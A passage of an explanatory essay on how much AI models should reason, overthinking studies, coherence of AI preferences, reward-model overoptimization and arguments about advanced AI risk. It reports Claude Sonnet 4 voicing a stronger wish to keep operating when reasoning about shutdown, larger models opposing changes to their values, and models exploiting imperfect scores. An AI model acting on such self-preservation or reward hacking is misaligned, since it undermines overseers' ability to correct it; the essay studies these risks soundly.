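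It also helped that OpenAI had reason to think the search would succeed. It started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. The rumours were actually about work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on the problem without viscosity, and there has been a dispute over credit. Even an inaccurate rumour can raise the expected value of further computation by making a solution seem within reach.

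OpenAI does not report whether 1,000 agents, or a weaker model with 10,000 agents, would also have succeeded, so we can't tell how much of the result came from more search and how much from a better model. Some public models can work in large groups too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model coordinated hundreds of other agents in the company's tests, sometimes more than a thousand.

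### When more reasoning stops helping

On most problems, a single model gains a lot from its first few thousand tokens of reasoning and much less from later ones. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two models with publicly available weights, R1-32B and s1-32B. They used budget forcing to stop each model's reasoning at set lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition.

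| Tokens of reasoning | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Researchers often describe this pattern as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. Here the rise is large, but the drop after 12,000 tokens is only about half a problem out of 60 for R1-32B and one problem for s1-32B.

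Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues say that they took one fixed answer to each of the 60 problems at each length. Accuracy should therefore change in steps of 1.67 percentage points, and 55.8 per cent should be impossible. They report that from 8,000 tokens onwards, R1-32B's answers changed from right to wrong 61 times and from wrong to right 43 times. This would lower accuracy by 30 points, but the table shows a slight rise. The study is therefore better evidence that the benefits of reasoning diminish than that reasoning becomes harmful.

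It also found that the best length depends on the problem. On another set of mathematics questions, R1-32B's accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. A fixed limit would therefore waste effort on some problems and stop too soon on others.

A model can abandon a right answer as it keeps reasoning. In one counting problem, R1-32B reached the correct answer, 220, by 4,000 tokens. It then checked its work, wrongly concluded that it had counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it.

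### Cutting the reasoning short

*Overthinking* is reasoning beyond the point where it helps. If a model finds the right answer after 500 tokens and then reasons for another 5,000, the extra reasoning only wastes time and money if the model keeps its answer, but causes a mistake if the model switches to a different one.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separated the two by cutting completed chains of reasoning short. Their method has four steps:

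1. Let the model reason for as long as it likes, and divide its reasoning into steps.
2. Go back to the beginning and keep only the first step, then the first two, and so on. Also include a version with no reasoning at all.
3. After each cut, add a sentence that makes the model answer immediately.
4. Find the earliest cut that gives the right answer, and see whether the model's final answer is still right.

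The study mainly tested models that reason about images, but it also tested two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on AIME problems. Qwen3 averaged 372 steps and got 58 per cent of the problems right. If it had always stopped at its first right answer, it would have averaged 30 steps and got 92 per cent right. For InternS1, the same change would have raised accuracy from 39 to 72 per cent. On a third of the problems, each model reached the right answer but didn't end with it.

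These gains are larger than any real stopping rule could achieve, because stopping at the first right answer requires already knowing the right answer. The calculation assumes the same perfect checker as before, but applies it to the steps of one attempt instead of to 20 separate attempts. If a model switches between two answers and one of them is right, it is counted as having found the right answer, even if its reasoning gave no good grounds for preferring that one.

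Guessing can have the same effect. If a model makes a new random guess after each of ten steps on a question with four options, it has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost right answers more often on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are less likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing can't explain much of that result, though wavering between answers still could.

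Caldarella and colleagues also tested a stopping rule that can be used without knowing the correct answer. When the image models stopped once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, they used about half as many steps, but their accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent, so a stable answer is not a reliable signal to stop.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models with publicly available weights on mathematics, science and programming questions, with 16 chains of reasoning for each question. They cut the chains off at different points and had the model answer 16 times after each cut, so that a single lucky guess would count for less. They recorded how often the model was right, then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy.

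| Questions | Tokens after the most accurate point | Accuracy lost by continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed mathematics (MATH500) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

On MATH500, most of the extra reasoning was wasteful but nearly harmless. On the science questions, a smaller share of the reasoning came after the best stopping point, but it did more harm. Shortening a model's reasoning may therefore save a lot of computation without preventing many mistakes.

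The estimated loss of accuracy is probably still too high, because Guan and colleagues picked the best cut after seeing the results. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right at every cut, so that reasoning makes no difference. With 16 answers at each of 33 cuts, the best cut will look about 75 per cent accurate on average by chance, and continuing past it will seem to lower accuracy by 25 points. This overestimate is smaller when a model is nearly always right, which may be one reason the loss on MATH500 was so small.

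Larger models lost fewer points. Among three versions of DeepSeek-R1, the average loss was 13.4 points for the smallest, 9.5 for the middle and 8.9 for the largest. The larger of two Qwen3 models lost 5.6 points, and the smaller lost 9.1. This suggests that more capable models are less likely to abandon a right answer, although the losses could also be smaller because the bias towards lucky cuts shrinks as accuracy rises.

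Guan and colleagues then compared three ways a model could decide how long to reason: choosing between full reasoning and none before it starts, setting a token limit for each question, or deciding when to stop as it reasons. With perfect information, deciding during reasoning works best. Similarly, the renter in the earlier example did better by judging each flat as she saw it than by fixing the number of viewings in advance. All the published stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of what was possible.

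### Hard problems lead to long answers

Many studies have found that a model's longer answers are less accurate on average. This is weak evidence of overthinking because hard problems cause both long reasoning and mistakes. The residents in Norman's trial also spent longer on the cases they got wrong.

Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 90 per cent right, and 8,000 tokens on each hard problem and gets 40 per cent right. Its long answers are much less accurate than its short ones. But if it would have got only 20 per cent of the hard problems right with 2,000 tokens each, the extra reasoning doubled its accuracy on them.

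Zhou and colleagues run into this difficulty when they try to show that budget forcing did not cause the decline in accuracy. Among answers that R1-32B made long without budget forcing, accuracy fell from 54 per cent at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47 per cent at 12,000 to 16,000. We would expect this decline even if reasoning never did any harm, because the model probably spent the most tokens on the hardest problems.

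Comparing several answers to the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but other factors can still link length to mistakes. Metel and colleagues explain that a model that starts well may go straight to the answer, while one that makes an early mistake may reason for a long time trying to recover. The mistake then causes the extra length rather than resulting from it. To find out what extra reasoning does, researchers have to change its length themselves, by cutting it short or forcing it to continue.

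Part of the harm from long reasoning may come from failed attempts that the model can still refer back to. Metel and colleagues developed a method that makes a model reconsider its answer many times but lets it refer back only to the problem, the first attempt and the shortest later one. In two small models, accuracy stayed much steadier with this method than under ordinary budget forcing, which leaves every earlier attempt in view.

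### Problems that make longer reasoning worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. In one task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, with a 61 per cent chance that they are particular varieties, and is asked how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but the irrelevant probability can lead models to attempt a calculation.

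In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, of which study time was the most useful. With more reasoning, some models gave more weight to facts such as sleep and stress, which sounded relevant but predicted grades less well. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Similarly, the renter with only two flats to learn from does better by ignoring some of what she knows.

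Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models resisted these details but were more easily misled by questions that resembled familiar problems. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed a stronger wish to keep operating when it reasoned longer about being shut down.

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning would backfire, so their results show that it can happen, not that it usually does. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, but the most reasoning is still not always best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, reports that the model did best at running a simulated vending machine business at "high" effort, its second- or third-highest level, and not at "max".

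### Do newer models need fewer tokens?

To reach the same accuracy, the best recent models usually need no more tokens than their predecessors, and often far fewer. But at maximum effort, newer models may use more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives each model the same set of tasks, combines the scores into an Intelligence Index, and reports the average number of output tokens per task.

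| Models compared, at maximum effort | Scores | Output tokens used by the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5 | 66 and 62 | About 1.7 times as many |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 and 53 | About a third as many |
| GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (coding tasks) | 62 and 55 | A third as many |

Fable 5.1's two scores differ because they come from different versions of the index. Users can run Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at one of them it matched or beat Fable 5's score without using more tokens. The newer model therefore doesn't need more tokens to match Fable 5, though the first comparison appears to show that it does. It used more tokens at maximum effort because the extra tokens let it reach a higher score.

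Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest effort level and 66 at its highest, where it used eleven times as many tokens. Going from the second-highest level to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

GPT-6 Astra, released about a week after Fable 5.1, is a clearer case of getting better results with fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports that, in its simulations of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 per cent of them at about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes each.

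Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, so later scores are not comparable with these, but the trend continued. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in November, lists the models that no other model beats on both score and token use. All were OpenAI's except Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest score.

A larger model does more computation for each token, so using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean less computation. Prices are only a rough guide to computation per token, but OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens and still cost about 15 per cent more. Astra may therefore have used fewer tokens partly because it did more work per token.

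A model can also stop too soon. On a test based on work from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Taking fewer turns may have caused the lower score, although the two models differ in many other ways.

### Do models know when to stop?

There is much less evidence that newer models are better at judging how much reasoning a task needs. A model could halve its average token use by skipping reasoning on easy problems, or just by reasoning less on every problem. The average would be the same either way, and chess players' average thinking time has the same limitation.

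Research on earlier models found that they matched their effort to difficulty only loosely. Hu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models reasoned longer as puzzles became more complex, but less on the most complex ones, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This could be a mistake or a sensible response to a problem the model has no chance of solving. Another study found that the length of reasoning often depended on how similar a problem was to the model's training data, not on how much computation it required.

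Developers now train models to make this judgement themselves. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Fable 5.2 decides when and how long to think, while the user's chosen effort level controls how deeply it thinks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says the effort level also affects how much other work the model does, such as reading files and running tests.

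According to the same guide, raising the effort level is likely to help if the model failed because it skipped a file or did not run the tests. If the model had all the relevant information, clearly tried, and was still wrong, the guide recommends switching to a more capable model. Extra effort has the same limit for doctors reflecting on a diagnosis.

Outside researchers can't test whether Fable 5.2 stops at the right time by cutting its reasoning short, as Guan and colleagues did with other models, because Anthropic doesn't let users set a token limit for the model's thinking or write the beginning of its reply. They can compare its results on each problem at different effort levels, which would at least show whether it uses its extra tokens on the problems where they improve the answer.

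## What does the human evidence imply about advanced AI?

The human evidence shows that very capable decision-makers can get excellent results after examining only a few options. It shows almost nothing about how far they would go to achieve a goal, which is mostly what worries people about advanced AI. Experiments on AI models are more direct evidence, but they have mainly measured how consistent models are and what happens when models optimize an imperfect score.

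### The hopeful argument

A hopeful argument from human experience runs as follows:

1. The most capable people do not maximize. Chess masters consider a handful of moves, and experienced doctors a handful of illnesses.
2. People have become more capable without turning into maximizers.
3. Capable AI systems will resemble capable people in this respect.
4. Therefore, a capable AI system need not pursue a goal to destructive extremes.

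If "maximize" means searching exhaustively, the first premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A chess master who considers three moves is still trying to win, and ignoring thirty others doesn't help her opponent. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions. Selective search can be very strong optimization, because the result is what matters to everyone else. If "maximize" means getting the best attainable result, the first two premises are doubtful, since more capable people generally come closer to it.

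The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Many brilliant people stop work at the end of the day, which shows that a capable agent need not go to extremes. But to conclude that capable AI systems probably won't, we would need some reason to think they will share whatever makes those people stop.

### Pursuing a goal without maximizing

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on how people search. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) A perfect utility maximizer would have a reason to control anything that might help it, which would bring it into conflict with everyone else. But perfect maximization requires more computation than any physical system can do. Real agents are therefore at most what Grace calls *pseudo-agents*, which push towards certain outcomes without taking every opportunity to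 bring them about. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A system that built a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees would be much closer to a maximizer, and humans fall in between.

Grace thinks many useful AI systems could be weak pseudo-agents. A housekeeping robot might consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to get houses tidied. Companies might also prefer such systems if a maximizer does damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

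Some people expect an inconsistent system to make itself more consistent, because its inconsistency makes it worse off by its own standards. Grace replies that the attempt may fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than successful repairs, but doesn't know.

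Grace also points out that the usual argument for AI risk would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, yet we don't expect them to destroy the world. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. Grace accepts that this may be the relevant difference, but says the argument for AI risk should then include it.

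Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but saw no case that it was overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, disputed her counterarguments point by point, partly because they expected a larger gap between human values and those of AI systems. In one of Grace's hopeful scenarios, customers mostly want systems that transform inputs in a known way, as image generators do. This scenario has since become less likely, because developers now also sell agents that work towards a goal for hours.

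### Are cleverer agents less coherent?

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) went further than Grace and proposed that agents become *less* coherent as they become more intelligent. If this "hot mess" theory is right, a very intelligent AI would be more likely to act inconsistently than to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly.

To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organizations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal would explain each one's behaviour. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them the hypothesis. Within each category, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

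The people ranking intelligence largely agreed with one another, but those ranking coherence often didn't, so they may each have understood the question differently. Another problem, Sohl-Dickstein suggests, is that we may fail to understand what cleverer creatures are doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle us.

Even if the ranking is right, it is only partly reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the agent becomes five times as effective. A reader of his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objected that it seems to assume an agent can harm only those less coherent than itself. Humans have driven many species to extinction without being more coherent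 than those species.

### Measuring inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped test the idea on AI models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is scattered, as in the section on simple rules. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

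Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming task, so hard questions, which lead to both long reasoning and scattered errors, don't fully explain it. Averaging several answers made errors less incoherent, but an agent usually can't average actions it cannot undo.

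The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as incoherent, or slightly more so, on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the size of these models increased, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

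*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, argues that this measure has little to do with whether a model pursues a goal. For example, suppose the right estimate of a flat's rent is €1,000. One model's estimates average €1,100, with a standard deviation of €50. Its expected squared error is 100² + 50² = 12,500, of which variance makes up 20 per cent. A better model's estimates average €1,010, with a standard deviation of €20. Its expected squared error is only 500, but variance makes up 80 per cent of it. By this measure the better model's errors are four times as incoherent, even though its estimates are more accurate and more consistent.

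In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they revised their summary. They still maintain that the measure helps predict what failures will look like. If a model's rare failures differ each time, they are at least unlikely to be part of a plan.

However, these tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the models for the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that capable models will consistently pursue it, because both variance and the other source of bias shrink as models improve. The experiments are therefore some evidence against AI systems inventing a goal and sticking to it, but not against AI systems consistently pursuing a goal that their developers chose badly.

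### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs that larger language models are more coherent. They had 23 models choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders.

They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives each event an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and predicts that a model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

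Φ[(*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better, and their preferences were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three events circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

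The modest link between ability and consistency among people weakens the third premise of the hopeful argument. But consistent preferences can be mild. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, for example, although they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. They took 100 of the statements and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Versions of a statement about free speech, for instance, might range from criticizing a mayor in private to criticizing the government on television. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated statement, it should also prefer every stronger version to that statement. The table shows how often the whole sequence was in order.

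| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The models' average pass rate was 59.5 per cent, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. Reasoning usually helped, though not for GLM-4.5. The test is strict because a single reversal fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps independently went wrong 8 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of sequences would pass. The models' preferences were therefore mostly in the right order, but less consistent than the 2025 results suggested.

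Other studies raise similar doubts. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, warn that survey design may partly determine the cultural values that models appear to hold. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could reproduce six models' estimates of what a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels, although the models were guessing someone else's preferences rather than reporting their own.

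Models may not act on the preferences they state. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models made consistent choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that the best entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the writing without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

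The models could have done better work, because simply urging them to try hard produced a winning text 76.8 per cent of the time. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. However, they may not have believed the promises, and a short writing task gives a model little opportunity to pursue an outcome. The experiment shows that a consistent ranking of outcomes is not the same as a drive to bring them about.

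### When a high score stops meaning a good result

An AI system can cause trouble by optimizing even if it has no goals of its own. Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A renter who picks the flat with the best photographs will probably get a nice flat if she chooses from five, but if she chooses from five thousand, the best photographs may reflect the photographer's skill more than the quality of the flat.

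Developers face this problem when they train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve another model's answers. The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

We can calculate how far this shifts the model from its ordinary behaviour. Rank all its possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and call an answer's position *u*. Ordinary answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of *n* falls near *u* with a relative likelihood of *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The usual measure of the shift, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average logarithm of this figure over the answers we keep. Since the average of ln *u* for those answers is −1/*n*, the shift is

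ln *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is an upper limit rather than an exact value. The calculation assumes that the model almost never repeats an answer. If the model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the shift cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. The paper also proves a limit on how often the chosen answer outscores a single ordinary one.

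| Answers sampled | Largest possible shift | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The shift grows slowly, so choosing among 16 answers is fairly mild selection. It can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely. If a model gives some dangerous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 sampling will choose it at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. But the effect multiplies over a long task. If an agent picks the best of 16 actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become about a trillion times as likely.

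In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the quality of the answers. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly on a small model's score, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in the true score followed

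gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the shift, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the shift. If the peak came at 16 answers, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 4,200. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score that selection could reach.

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 era, but later work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of the permitted shift or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once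 the amount of data is the limit, further optimization doesn't help, and more data improve performance only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would improve it by at most about 41 per cent.

### Are better candidates safer than more selection?

Greater capability can improve results by producing better candidates as well as by enabling more search. An AI system that scores well because its first candidates are good needs less selection, but whether that makes it safer depends on why those candidates are good.

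Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both vary by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary model's best answer out of 16 will score about 2.5 above its average, but only half of that is real quality. The other 1.25 is luck. Now consider three better models:

- One has learned from good examples, and its typical answer really is 1.25 better. It matches the ordinary model's true result without any selection, and its score isn't inflated.
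- Another has learned from the same examples but also picks the best of 16. Its result is better still, but its score is again inflated by 1.25.
- A third has trained on the score itself until its typical answer scores 2.5 higher. If half of that is error, it has the same inflated score as the ordinary model, even though it writes only one answer.

Gao and colleagues' results fit the second case. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but the gap between apparent and true scores was almost the same for both models, and their true scores peaked after almost the same shift.

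In the third case, the selection happened during training, so counting the options a model considers when it answers would miss it. Best-of-16 sampling can make a dangerous answer at most 16 times as likely, but training has no such fixed limit. A more capable model may also find ways to exploit the score that a weaker one would never produce. At least in this simple example, real quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind alone could not make the true score fall, so any fall must come from something worse happening at the extremes.

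Better candidates are therefore safer if they come from a better source than the score and developers use the improvement to select less, but the advantage disappears if developers use it to push the score higher.

### How far does the human evidence extend?

Grace disagrees that people are too similar to one another to support inferences about AI. Human performance varies widely, at least in chess, where the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 Elo points. By comparison, the gap between random play and an amateur may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points, though this range comes from guesses on an internet forum.

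But people vary little in how much they can search. The grandmaster in Campitelli's study examined only about four times as many positions as the club player, a tiny difference compared with how many more a chess program can examine. People also have similar brains, get tired, can hold only so much in mind, and have perhaps 16 waking hours a day for all their goals. These limits give them reasons to stop searching that have nothing to do with moderation. An AI system can work through the night, and its developers can run thousands of copies. It still has to pay for computation, but if each step of thinking uses less of its resources than it would of a person's, it has reason to take more steps.

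The tasks limit what we can infer about advanced AI more than the participants do. In nearly all of them, researchers decided in advance what counted as success, such as a good move, the right diagnosis or an accurate forecast. Participants could pursue it only by legitimate means, and the task ended when they gave an answer. A chess experiment, for example, can't show whether a grandmaster would bribe the arbiter. The closest evidence is the suspicion that some superforecasters made overconfident forecasts to finish first, and the finding that Chilean pupils' small gifts to a schoolmate were not clearly related to their maths scores. Neither is much evidence of what people do with real power.

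The strongest case for optimism about advanced AI therefore rests on grounds other than how experts search. In people, great ability can coexist with limited aims, even though nobody deliberately trained them to have such aims, as developers can with AI systems. Customers also have reasons to want systems that stay within their role. So far, models' stated preferences seem to have little effect on how hard they work, and their failures on long tasks are more often erratic than systematic.

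The strongest case for worry requires only a system that is much more capable than the people around it and was trained on a score that differs from what they want. Such a system could do great damage even if it were inconsistent, examined few options and stopped well short of the maximum score. People also restrain themselves partly because they need others and cannot overpower them, and a very capable AI system might have neither reason.

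A direct test would give AI systems of different capability the same goal, tell them how much is enough, and leave them able to continue. Researchers could then record whether the more capable systems stop, and whether they break rules or take resources they don't need. None of the studies of chess players, doctors or forecasters tested anything like this.
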